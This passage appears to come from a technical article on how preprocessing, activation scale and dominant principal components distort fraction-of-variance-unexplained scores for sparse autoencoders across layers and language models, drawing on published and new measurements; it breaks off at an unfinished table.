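$$c^2\big(\lVert \mathbf{x}' - \hat{\mathbf{x}}'\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0\big) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 + c^2\lambda\,\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0 .$$

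A coefficient of $\lambda$ on the scaled activations is equivalent to $c^2\lambda$ on the original ones. With an L1 penalty, the factor is $c$ instead, because the weights shrink along with the activations.

If the same coefficient $\lambda$ is applied to unscaled activations from several layers, the penalty is relatively weaker where activations are larger. Activating another direction lowers this loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1% of the average squared length at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL, it is only 0.04% at layer 41. The SAE at layer 41 would use many more directions per token and explain more of the variance, so layer 41 would look easier to reconstruct only because its penalty was weaker relative to its activations.

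Lieberum and colleagues scale each layer first so that the penalty coefficient means roughly the same thing everywhere. Scaling also lets them use one smoothing width, 0.001, when JumpReLU SAEs learn their thresholds. TopK SAEs have no penalty coefficient, so $k$ limits L0 in the same way at any scale. McDougall and colleagues penalize the squared difference between the number of active directions and a chosen target, which also helps bring different layers to a similar L0.

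Anthropic's rule and Gemma Scope's can give very different scales if the data include extreme tokens. Suppose 99 tokens have length 1 and one has length 100. Anthropic's rule divides by the average length, which is about 2, and Gemma Scope's divides by the root of the average squared length, which is about 10. An ordinary token is left with 25% of the intended squared length under Anthropic's rule and 1% under Gemma Scope's. An L0 penalty set to the same fraction of the intended squared length under both rules would therefore be about 25 times as severe for ordinary tokens under Gemma Scope's. Gemma Scope avoids most of this difference by excluding BOS tokens.

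### The same scale but a different shape

Even with a common scale and a similar L0, FVU can rank layers misleadingly, because PC1's share of the variance changes with depth. Delisle and Tan measured this share at every layer of Pythia-160M, using about 66,000 activations from 88 articles. The last column of the table below shows the variance explained by a hypothetical SAE that reconstructs PC1 perfectly and misses 20% of the remaining variance.

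| Layer | PC1 share | Variance explained by the hypothetical SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% | 82.0% |
| 1 | 21.0% | 84.2% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 98.5% |
| 6 | 92.4% | 98.5% |
| 9 | 78.1% | 95.6% |
| 10 | 45.4% | 89.1% |
| 11 | 64.0% | 92.8% |

Outside PC1, the SAE is equally good at every layer, but its score rises by more than 16 percentage points between layers 0 and 3 and then falls by 9 between layers 6 and 10. Someone plotting these scores might conclude that the middle layers are especially well suited to sparse dictionaries.

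Delisle and Tan also ran the same text through three copies of the model with random weights. PC1's share stayed between 3.7% and 5.0% after every layer, so the concentration comes from training rather than from stacking layers. The rise and fall in the trained model fit the usual course of massive activations. The partial return to 64% at the last layer is harder to explain. After the model's final normalization, which puts all tokens on a similar scale, the share is only 6.0%.

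The contrast is even sharper in Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for 93.8% of the variance at layer 3, 93.0% at layer 12 and 11.1% at the final layer, 23. The same hypothetical SAE would explain 98.6% of the variance at layer 12 and 82.2% at layer 23.

Released dictionaries show that this can reverse a ranking in practice. The next table gives Delisle and Tan's results for SAEs with about 16,000 directions from Gemma Scope (for Gemma-2-9B) and Gemma Scope 2 (for Gemma-3-1B). The results exclude start, end and padding tokens.

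| Model | Layer | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 114 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 127 | 0.181 | 0.282 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35 | 122 | 0.251 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 | 58 | 0.061 | 0.130 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 13 | 61 | 0.124 | 0.274 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22 | 62 | 0.200 | 0.273 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the SAE for layer 21 has the best total FVU and the worst content FVU, even though it uses the most directions per token. In Gemma-3-1B, the SAE for layer 13 seems far better than the one for layer 22, but outside PC1 the two are nearly tied. The SAE for layer 7 is best on both measures.

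The ratio of the two scores also puts a lower limit on PC1's share. Content FVU is never more than total FVU divided by $1-w_1$, so

$$w_1 \ge 1 - \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}.$$

This gives at least 4%, 36% and 5% for layers 9, 21 and 35 of Gemma-2-9B, and at least 53%, 55% and 26% for layers 7, 13 and 22 of Gemma-3-1B. Masking special tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that layers have similar variance, even in the Gemma models.

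Content FVU is a fairer basis for comparing layers than total FVU, but some layers may still be easier to reconstruct than others. In Pythia-160M, PC2 holds about 9% of the variance outside PC1 at layer 6 and about 15% at layer 10, so the remaining variance is distributed differently at the two layers. Lawson and colleagues point out that early layers probably encode mainly the token and its position, while later layers can encode more complex properties of the surrounding text. A large dictionary could do well at an early layer by keeping a direction for each common token, so a lower content FVU there might reflect an easier target rather than a better SAE.

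Splice cost doesn't use variance, but it also depends on depth. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with identical settings on three layers of Pythia-1.4B, the next-token loss with reconstructions in place was 3.25 at layer 3, 3.23 at layer 12 and 3.67 at layer 23. The unmodified model is the same in all three cases, so splice cost is about 0.44 higher at the last layer than at layer 12. One likely reason is that no later block can compensate for an error at layer 23. Splice cost measures how much damage the reconstruction causes at each layer, but not how much of that damage is due to the dictionary and how much to the layer's sensitivity.

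### One dictionary for several layers

Some dictionaries cover more than one layer, and giving them a single score implicitly compares the layers. Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on activations from every layer of a model, treating a token's vector at each layer as a separate training example. They hoped to follow a direction through the network, which is difficult with a separate dictionary for each layer.

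If $V_\ell$ is the variance at layer $\ell$ and each layer has its own mean, the pooled score for such an SAE is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{all}} = \sum_\ell \left(\frac{V_\ell}{\sum_m V_m}\right)\text{FVU}_\ell .$$

Each layer's weight is its share of the variance summed over layers. If activation length grows 4.5% per layer over 48 layers, the last eight layers have 51% of the weight and the first 24 have 11%. An SAE could then fail badly throughout the first half of the network with little effect on its score. In models with massive activations, the middle layers can dominate instead because of their large variance along PC1. Even if ordinary variance were equal at all layers of Pythia-160M, layer 3 would have over 12 times the weight of layer 0.

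Using one mean for all layers adds another distortion, because the divisor then also includes the differences between the layers' means. A reconstruction that only output each layer's mean would appear to explain some of the variance.

Differences in scale between layers also affect training when one SAE is trained on several layers. Lawson and colleagues minimized FVU instead of MSE because MSE would give the most weight to the layers with the largest activations. FVU divides the error by the variance, which corrects the weighting only if the variance is computed separately for each layer. Dividing by a single variance for all layers combined would only rescale the loss, leaving the layers' relative weights unchanged. They also standardized the activation vectors to zero mean and unit variance before encoding them, which removes much of the difference in scale if the error is computed on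 the standardized vectors.

In another version, they applied a learned linear map plus a constant to each layer, meant to translate its activations into the form used at the final layer, and computed reconstruction errors on the translated vectors. Such a map can change FVU by stretching some directions and shrinking others. For Pythia-410M, translation lowered the average FVU from 0.081 to 0.073, but the increase in next-token loss grew from 0.41 to 0.83. The two FVUs measure errors in different coordinates, so the lower one is not evidence of a better reconstruction of the original activations.

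A crosscoder joins the activations from several layers end to end and reconstructs them from one shared set of weights. The squared length of the joined vector is the sum of the layers' squared lengths, so without scaling, the layer with the longest vectors contributes most to the loss. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers of each Gemma 3 model and scaled each layer's activations separately to a mean squared length of 1. They report that this scaling makes training more stable.

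Scaling each layer separately equalizes their total variance, but not their variance outside PC1. If a crosscoder covers layers 12 and 23 of Pythia-1.4B, each scaled to a total variance of 1, the variance outside PC1 is 0.07 at layer 12 and 0.89 at layer 23. The same percentage error in that variance adds nearly 13 times as much to the loss at layer 23 as at layer 12, so training puts much less weight on reconstructing layer 12's content outside PC1.

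Delisle and Tan tested the effect of a larger PC1 more directly. They trained crosscoders on two identical copies of layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, then on the same pair with the PC1 component doubled in the second copy. Nothing outside PC1 differed between the two experiments, but content FVU rose from 0.366 to 0.445. With PC1 bypass it rose less, from 0.275 to 0.305. The increase that remains under bypass must have another cause, possibly input scaling, since doubling PC1 also changes the number the inputs are divided by.

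The safest way to score a multi-layer dictionary is to compute FVU separately for each layer, using that layer's own mean and variance, and to report PC1's share or content FVU alongside it. An unweighted average of the layer scores can serve as a summary, since it at least keeps large activations from determining the weights. L0 comparisons also need to account for how many layers each dictionary covers, because a crosscoder with an L0 of 150 uses 150 directions for all four layers together, while four separate SAEs, each with an L0 of 50, use 200 in total.

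### Reconstructing only what is new at each layer

Much of a layer's activation is information carried forward from earlier layers, and separate SAEs each have to learn it again. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, tried removing the predictable part first. For each pair of consecutive selected layers, they fitted a linear map that predicts the later activation from the earlier one:

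$$\mathbf{h}_2 = A\mathbf{h}_1 + \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{r}.$$

A residualized SAE, or ReSAE, learns to reconstruct only the remainder $\mathbf{r}$. To rebuild the full activation, the method applies the map to the *reconstructed* earlier activation and adds the SAE's output. The error at the later layer is therefore $A\mathbf{e}_1 + \mathbf{e}_r$, where $\mathbf{e}_1$ is the earlier layer's reconstruction error and $\mathbf{e}_r$ is the error in reconstructing $\mathbf{r}$.

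Poduval and colleagues compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, with 40 to 320 active directions per layer. On the full activations, ordinary SAEs explained 82.3 to 90.2% of the variance and ReSAEs explained 78.0 to 86.4%. On the remainders that they were trained to reconstruct, ReSAEs explained 69.6 to 83.2%. This last range is lowest because the linear map has already removed the variance that was easiest to predict, so the remainder is harder to reconstruct. The lower scores are therefore not a worse result on the same task.

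The order changed when Poduval and colleagues measured next-token loss. They replaced all four layers at once with reconstructions computed from the unmodified model's activations, and ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level. With 320 active directions per layer, ReSAEs reached a loss of 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. In a harder test, each later SAE received activations altered by the earlier replacements. Ordinary SAEs then did better with the fewest active directions, but ReSAEs did better at 160 and 320.

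The advantage was clearer in Gemma-2-9B, where Poduval and colleagues replaced between four and seven layers, with 160 active directions in each. In the harder test, ReSAEs increased the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, depending on layer spacing, while ordinary SAEs increased it by 1.59 to 2.37.

Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs put more of their capacity into what later layers use and less into information the model only passes along. That is plausible, but the linear maps may account for some of the result, since they add many parameters that ordinary SAEs lack. L0 is not quite comparable either, because a ReSAE's reconstruction at layer 18 depends on active directions from all four dictionaries, so "160 active directions" can mean up to 640. When all four layers are replaced together, both methods use the same total, so comparing their loss is fairer than comparing variance explained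 at a single later layer.

Poduval and colleagues tested whether a classifier would stop relying on a misleading cue after they removed directions associated with it from Pythia-1.4B. Ordinary SAEs usually scored higher than ReSAEs on this test.

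## How does rescaling or filtering activations change the reported score?

Dividing every activation at a layer by the same number leaves FVU unchanged. Other common preprocessing steps treat some tokens or directions differently from others, so they change FVU if researchers measure the error before undoing them. These steps can also change the SAE itself, because training may then minimize a differently weighted error.

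### One formula for all the transformations

Choose a set of perpendicular axes, and let $e_{ti}$ be the squared error on token $t$ along axis $i$, in the original units. If preprocessing multiplies token $t$ by $a_t$ and axis $i$ by $b_i$, the total squared error in the transformed space is

$$\sum_t\sum_i a_t^2\, b_i^2\, e_{ti}.$$

FVU in that space is this sum divided by the total squared distance of the transformed activations from their mean. In the table, $n_t$ is the length of token $t$'s activation vector, $m_t$ is the mean of that vector's $d$ coordinates, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$.

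| Preprocessing | $a_t$ | $b_i$ | Needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by one number $c$ | $1/c$ | 1 | $c$ |
| Divide each token by its length | $1/n_t$ | 1 | $n_t$ for every token |
| Subtract the mean across coordinates | 1 | 0 along one direction, 1 elsewhere | $m_t$ for every token |
| Whitening | 1 | $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ | The dataset mean and a $d \times d$ matrix |
| Drop high-norm tokens | 0 or 1 | 1 | Nothing, but users need the cutoff |

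Subtracting the mean $m_t$ from every coordinate removes the activation's component along the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. This is the same as removing PC1, except that the direction is fixed in advance. The subtraction barely reduces massive activations. If one of GPT-2's 768 coordinates is 3,000 and the others are near zero, $m_t$ is about 3.9, and subtracting it removes only 1/768 of the vector's squared length.

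### Dividing each token by its length

Researchers often combine the two per-token steps:

$$\mathbf{y}_t = \frac{\mathbf{x}_t - m_t\mathbf{1}}{n_t}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t = n_t\,\hat{\mathbf{y}}_t + m_t\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $n_t$ is the length of $\mathbf{x}_t - m_t\mathbf{1}$. The SAE reconstructs $\mathbf{y}_t$, and the saved $n_t$ and $m_t$ turn its output back into an activation. A squared error of $e_t$ in the original units is $e_t/n_t^2$ in the normalized space.

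Every $\mathbf{y}_t$ has length 1, so the average squared distance of these vectors from their mean $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ is $1 - \lVert\bar{\mathbf{y}}\rVert^2$. Pooled FVU in the normalized space is therefore

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{1-\lVert\bar{\mathbf{y}}\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{e_t}{n_t^2}.$$

A formula that pools over normalized activations gives an equally weighted average of per-token ratios, multiplied by a constant, so it behaves much like per-token FVU on the original activations.

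Centering activations on the dataset mean and dividing each by its length also limits how far one extreme token can move the mean, which per-token FVU does not do. In the earlier example of 99 ordinary tokens and one extreme token, pooled variance explained was 99.3%, the per-token version was 70.3%, and dropping the extreme token gave 39%. After centering and rescaling, the average relative error is still 0.297. In the simplest arrangement, where all the ordinary tokens have the same coordinate along the extreme token's direction, $\lVert\bar{\mathbf{y}}\rVert^2$ is about 0.49. FVU is then $0.297/0.514 \approx 0.58$, so the variance explained is 42%. This is close to 39% because one vector of length 1 can hardly move the mean of a hundred, whereas the original extreme token pulled the mean a long way towards itself.

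### OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) normalize activations for OpenAI's released GPT-2 small SAEs before encoding them and computing errors. They subtract from each activation the mean of its coordinates, then scale the result to unit length. Their "normalized MSE" divides the SAE's error by the error from always predicting the mean vector, so it is the pooled FVU of the normalized activations.

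Gao and colleagues scale activation vectors to the same length because the model's own blocks read the residual stream in normalized form. This also gives all tokens the same importance instead of weighting them by length. They believe one of its main effects is to reduce the weight of first positions. The reduction is large in GPT-2, where pooled FVU on raw activations gives a first token roughly 2,000 times the weight of an ordinary one.

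Delisle and Tan scored two of these dictionaries for layer 8 in the normalized space. The dictionary with 32,000 directions had a total FVU of 0.177 and a content FVU of 0.182, and the one with 128,000 had 0.146 and 0.151, respectively. Content FVU was 1.03 times total FVU for both. In the original activation space, the ratio for the same dictionary was 10.9.

By the lower limit used earlier to compare layers, PC1 holds at least 91% of the variance in the original space but could hold as little as 3% in the normalized space. Normalization has removed PC1's dominance, so a reader who saw only the ratio of 1.03 might wrongly conclude that GPT-2 has no dominant direction at this layer.

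Undoing the normalization also magnifies errors that were negligible before. If the SAE misses 1% of a first token's squared length, the error is a small fraction of an ordinary token's error in the normalized space. In the original space, it is a squared error of 90,000, compared with roughly 700 for an ordinary token. If one in every 128 tokens is a first token, it would contribute about as much squared error as the other 127 together.

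Which space is fairer depends partly on what happens to the first token later. The next block normalizes its input, so a 1% error in that token has little effect there. But late blocks in many models cancel the massive values by adding their negatives, which leaves any error at its full size. Normalizing also doesn't guarantee that the score tracks the effect on predictions. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that normalized MSE can be lower at the last layers than at earlier ones, even though replacing activations at the last layers damages predictions more.

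### Does the released code compute the paper's score?

The example in OpenAI's README for the released dictionaries computes a different quantity under the name "normalized_mse". It passes raw activations to the encoder, reconstructs them at their original scale and then calculates, for each token,

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}_t-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_t\rVert^2}.$$

The code divides by each token's own squared length, without subtracting the coordinate mean or the dataset mean. It prints one value per token and doesn't average them.

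Both differences can only lower the README's score relative to the paper's. Subtracting the coordinate mean never lengthens a vector, so $\lVert\mathbf{x}_t\rVert^2$ is at least $n_t^2$, and the README's ratio is at most $e_t/n_t^2$. The paper's score also divides by $1-\lVert\bar{\mathbf{y}}\rVert^2$, which is at most 1. The average of the README's values therefore can't exceed the paper's normalized MSE on the same tokens, provided the paper's divisor is accurate for those tokens. Gao and colleagues compute that divisor once, at the start of training.

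If $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ had length 0.5 and the coordinate means were negligible, a normalized MSE of 0.18 would be 0.135 in the README's version. Someone who compared the example's result with the paper's charts would think the dictionary was better than it is.

There seems to be another mismatch, but it is harmless. The GPT-2 dictionaries contain a direction for the first position, where its typical weight is 14.6 to 14.8. The directions have length 1, so a weight that large is hard to reconcile with inputs of length 1. The weight would make sense if the code divided by the standard deviation across coordinates, as layer normalization does, which gives vectors of length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. These are the length-1 vectors multiplied by a constant, which cancels in FVU.

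The README's version still counts each token equally when a user averages the results, which is the most important property of the paper's score. Computing ordinary pooled FVU on the same reconstructions is a much bigger change.

### Whitening

Whitening, which Shabalin and colleagues used for FLUX.1, gives every principal component unit variance:

$$y_i = \frac{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\epsilon}},$$

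where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of component $i$ and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. Undoing it requires the mean, the directions and the variances. These are the same for every token, so whitening doesn't add any per-token numbers to the SAE's output. For Gemma-2-2B, the matrix has about 5.3 million entries.

When $\epsilon$ is zero, FVU in the whitened space gives every principal component, including PC1, a weight of $1/d$. Components that hardly vary therefore count as much as PC1, even if they are mostly noise, so a dictionary can score badly for missing variation that has no effect on the model.

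Saraswatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they trained SAEs of two widths at several sparsity settings, with and without whitening, on 500 million tokens. They undid the whitening before computing explained variance, so the scores below refer to the original activations. Probing accuracy measures how well a single SAE direction detects a concept, averaged over 35 yes-or-no tasks.

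| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of misleading cues | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |

Whitening lowered both measures of fidelity and raised probing accuracy by about five percentage points in both ReLU and TopK SAEs. It also made the ReLU SAEs better at removing misleading cues from a classifier. The TopK SAEs scored slightly lower on that task, but the drop was not statistically significant. The TopK comparison is cleaner because L0 is the same with and without whitening. The ReLU pairs share a penalty coefficient, whose effect changes when the weights are in whitened units.

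Saraswatula and Klindt suggest that fidelity fell because whitening gives all directions equal importance, so the SAE may spend capacity on noise. That would follow directly if training minimized the error in the whitened space, but they undo the whitening before computing the training loss as well, so errors keep their original weights. If $W$ is the whitening matrix, the encoder computes $W_{\text{enc}}W(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})$, and the decoder's directions in the original space are the columns of $W^{-1}W_{\text{dec}}$. An ordinary SAE could have learned the products $W_{\text{enc}}W$ and $W^{-1}W_{\text{dec}}$ directly. So if decoder directions can have any length, whitened and ordinary TopK SAEs can represent the same reconstructions and have the same best possible error.

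The lower explained variance must then come from how training proceeds. Whitening changes the starting point and the size of each training step in different directions. Fixing the length of decoder directions in whitened units would also change which $k$ weights are largest. Equal importance could affect the result in either way, even though it isn't in the loss.

A simulation gives one reason why whitening might still produce more useful directions. Saraswatula and Klindt mixed two sparse signals and tried over a million pairs of directions for separating them. After whitening, the pairs that gave the sparsest output were largely the ones that recovered the original signals, but without whitening they were not. The simulation had only two dimensions rather than 2,304, but its result agrees with the probing scores, and both suggest that a 0.04 drop in explained variance is weak evidence of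 a worse dictionary.

### Training without high-norm tokens

A training filter sets $a_t$ to zero for any token above a cutoff. This removes the token's influence completely, whereas normalization reduces an extreme token's influence to that of an ordinary token. Filtering doesn't need to be undone afterwards, but the SAE is not trained on the removed tokens, so its output for them is an extrapolation.

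The Qwen Team says in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) that it filtered out activations with extreme norms to stabilize the reconstruction objective. These norms occurred most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of each sequence. The team did not publish the cutoff, so users can't tell exactly which activations the SAEs were meant to handle. The filter probably matters much less for the other five models in the collection.

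Some of the team's applications don't depend on reconstructing first tokens. To steer a model, they add a multiple of one SAE direction to the activation and leave the rest unchanged. To compare benchmarks, they record which directions are active at the last token of each question. A filter is reasonable for both purposes, but not for replacing activations with their reconstructions at every position.

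Qwen Scope's layer-7 SAE scores poorly when evaluated on all tokens, but this doesn't prove that the filter is the cause, since no unfiltered version exists for comparison. Proving it would require SAEs that differ only in their preprocessing.

### The same recipe with different preprocessing

Delisle and Tan trained such SAEs with 64 active directions per token and three random starting points for each method. They undid the preprocessing before measuring the scores, so all scores are in the original units. Their filter removed training tokens whose distance from the mean was more than ten times the median. "Ordinary tokens" are those below this cutoff. Coordinate normalization means subtracting the coordinate mean and dividing by the length.

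| Model | Preprocessing | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU, ordinary tokens | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 0.0043 | 0.137 | 0.136 | 4.114 |
| GPT-2 | Coordinate normalization | 0.0044 | 0.138 | | 4.129 |
| GPT-2 | Training filter | 3.53 | 76.9 | 0.134 | 5.320 |
| GPT-2 | Whitening | 0.0049 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 4.136 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 0.00040 | 0.323 | 0.278 | 2.505 |
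| Qwen-2.5-7B | Coordinate normalization | 0.00059 | 0.474 | | 2.656 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Training filter | 0.315 | 253 | 0.343 | 2.866 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Whitening | 0.00096 | 0.196 | 0.228 | 2.465 |

The loss is what the model achieves with reconstructions in place, so differences between a model's rows are also differences in splice cost.

On ordinary tokens in GPT-2, the SAE trained with the filter has a total FVU of 0.093, slightly better than the 0.094 of the unfiltered one. On all tokens, its FVU is 3.53, and next-token loss rises by 1.2. An SAE that output the mean on extreme tokens would have an FVU of about 1. This one does much worse because its encoder is linear until it selects the largest weights, so an input a hundred times longer than usual produces weights about a hundred times larger, on directions that training never adjusted for such inputs. About 70% of the resulting squared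 error lies outside PC1.

Total FVU can be low despite the failure. In Pythia-1.4B, the filtered SAE explains 92% of the total variance, but its content FVU is 1.85, and next-token loss rises from 3.20 to 3.50.

Filtering out extreme tokens doesn't necessarily improve reconstruction of ordinary tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised content FVU from 0.278 to 0.343. The reason isn't clear, but one possibility is that the inputs were still centered on a mean that extreme tokens had shifted, so the SAE had to reconstruct a large constant offset on every ordinary token with no extreme tokens to learn from.

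In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced content FVU by 39% but raised total FVU to 2.4 times the standard value. Next-token loss also fell, from 2.505 to 2.465, so content FVU reflects the change better than total FVU does.

The size of $\epsilon$ explains most of this. Delisle and Tan set it to $10^{-4}\lambda_1$, one ten-thousandth of the variance along PC1. In this model, the variances of the other 3,583 components total about $12 \times 10^{-4}\lambda_1$, so at most 12 of them can exceed $\epsilon$. For nearly all the rest, $\lambda_i + \epsilon$ is almost the same number, so the transformation multiplies them by almost the same factor and leaves their variances unequal. It mainly shrinks PC1, by a factor of about 100 relative to the small components. As expected, content FVU ends up close to the 0.20 that PC1 bypass achieves.

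After this shrinking, a squared error along PC1 counts about a ten-thousandth as much in the transformed space as the same error along a small component. Reconstructing PC1 very precisely therefore does little to reduce the error the SAE is trained on. From the totals in the table, the SAE misses about 0.07% of PC1's variance. This accounts for three-quarters of its total error, because everything outside PC1 amounts to only 0.12% of the total variance.

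In GPT-2, the same method slightly improved content FVU but raised the loss from 4.114 to 4.136. The SAE again misses roughly 0.07% of PC1's variance. Content FVU leaves out that error, but the model may be sensitive to it. In Gemma-2-2B, whitening barely changed content FVU or the loss but raised total FVU by 12%.

Coordinate normalization made little difference in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 and Pythia, dividing by length without subtracting the coordinate mean gave nearly the same content FVU, as expected if that mean is a small part of the vector. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, coordinate normalization raised total and content FVU by 47% and increased the loss by 0.15.

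Extreme tokens could account for the difference in Qwen. They contribute about 800 times as much variance as everything outside PC1. If the SAE's errors outside PC1 amount to a share $q$ of these tokens' squared distance from the mean, they add about $800q$ to content FVU, so a $q$ of only 0.02% would explain the increase from 0.323 to 0.474. Removing an error that small would barely improve the training objective on unit-length vectors, where ordinary tokens have relative errors hundreds of times larger. Multiplying by the saved length then restores the error to its full size. The higher loss suggests that the increase in FVU reflects real damage, but the results don't show how much of it comes from extreme tokens.

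### What to check before reading a score

Readers most need to know whether researchers measured the error before or after undoing the preprocessing. A published score from a normalized space can't be converted to the original space from the score alone. As with per-token and pooled FVU, the conversion depends on a covariance, in this case between a token's squared activation norm and its relative error. If a few tokens have very large norms, two dictionaries with the same normalized MSE can have very different errors in the original space. Converting a whitened score requires the error along each component, so in both cases someone has to run the dictionary again.

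Readers also need to know what information bypasses the SAE. Coordinate normalization saves two exact numbers for every token, which L0 normally leaves out. Delisle and Tan list them separately, as 64 + 2 coefficients. In Pythia-1.4B, the length of a token's activation vector is almost perfectly correlated with its PC1 coefficient, so restoring the length supplies most of what an ordinary SAE would need to reconstruct PC1, the direction with over 90% of the variance.

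For a filtered dictionary, the cutoff and the mean and median norm used to apply it matter as much as the score. Without them, a user can't tell which tokens the score covers and on which tokens the SAE is extrapolating.

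## Can scores be compared between models?

Two published scores can differ in more than preprocessing. Even when researchers treat every model identically, the models' activations can determine which dictionary seems best. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on the middle layers of nine language models, using the same recipe and an L0 of 64. The table lists the models from best to worst total FVU.

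| Model | Coordinates | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 0.089 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 0.238 |
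| Pythia-70M | 512 | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 0.080 |

Qwen-2.5-7B has the best total FVU but the worst content FVU. Pythia-70M has the best content FVU but ranks seventh on total FVU. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.33, so a model that does well on one tends to do slightly worse on the other.

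The reversal happens because total FVU is approximately content FVU multiplied by the share of variance outside PC1. That share ranges from 0.11% to 31%, a factor of about 270, while content FVU varies only by a factor of three, so the share almost completely determines the ranking. Sorting the models by PC1 share, which doesn't require training any SAEs, would give the same ranking as total FVU except that Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B would swap places.

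Splice cost doesn't track total FVU or content FVU. Gemma-2-9B has the worst total FVU but the lowest splice cost, though GPT-2's is nearly the same. Pythia-70M has the best content FVU but the second-highest splice cost. Splice cost isn't a fair comparison between models either, because it is a loss per token and tokenizers divide text differently. The same relative error may also disrupt later layers more in some models than in others.

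### What content FVU leaves unequal

Content FVU tends to rise with the width of the activation vector (rank correlation 0.86). An L0 of 64 is one active direction for every 8 coordinates in Pythia-70M, but only one for every 64 in Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE for Llama-3.1-8B would need an L0 of 512 to match Pythia-70M's proportion. That might not be fairer, because a model with vectors eight times as wide doesn't necessarily represent eight times as many things about each token.

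A baseline with the same number of coefficients as the SAE shows roughly how much easier the small models' activations are to reconstruct. When Delisle and Tan kept the best 64 principal components outside PC1 for each token, 21% of the variance outside PC1 was left unexplained in Pythia-70M and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. Dividing each SAE's content FVU by this baseline gives 0.39 for GPT-2, 0.42 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.55 for Pythia-70M and 0.67 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Pythia-70M falls from first place to eighth, so most of its advantage seems to come from having activations that are easy to summarize with 64 numbers.

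Vector width doesn't explain why Qwen ranks last. Gemma-2-9B has vectors of the same width and an SAE of the same size, but its content FVU is 0.217, compared with 0.330 for Qwen. With PC1 bypass, the two models are almost level, at 0.218 for Qwen and 0.215 for Gemma. Content FVU excludes PC1 from the score but doesn't remove its effect on training.

The SAEs also differ in how much data they had for their size. With a dictionary four times as wide as the vector, the encoder and decoder together have $8d^2$ weights, or about 2 million for Pythia-70M and 134 million for Llama-3.1-8B. Both SAEs were trained on the same five million tokens, using each token about 16 times. Overfitting seems to explain little of the difference, since Llama's content FVU was 0.247 on training text and 0.255 on test text. But the larger SAEs could still have needed more data or longer training.

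Models also differ in whether their tokenizers add a BOS token by default. Llama's and Gemma's do, while GPT-2's, Pythia's and Qwen's don't. Running without BOS removes PC1's dominance in Gemma-2-2B but slightly increases it in Llama-3.1-8B. If content FVU stayed the same, removing the token would raise Gemma-2-2B's total FVU about fourfold, to 0.19, and nearly halve Llama's, to 0.0045.

### Released dictionaries

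Public dictionaries differ in all these ways and in which tokens their developers excluded. Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for several collections. The median was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs and Llama Scope (for Llama-3.1-8B). It was 1.49 for Pythia and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen Scope, it was 98.8 when they kept the extreme tokens that its developers had filtered out of training.

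A ratio near 1 doesn't mean that the underlying model has no dominant direction. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the evaluation excluded start, end and padding tokens, and for OpenAI's SAEs it used normalized activations. Layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B shows how much such a choice can matter:

| SAE for layer 16 | Directions | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
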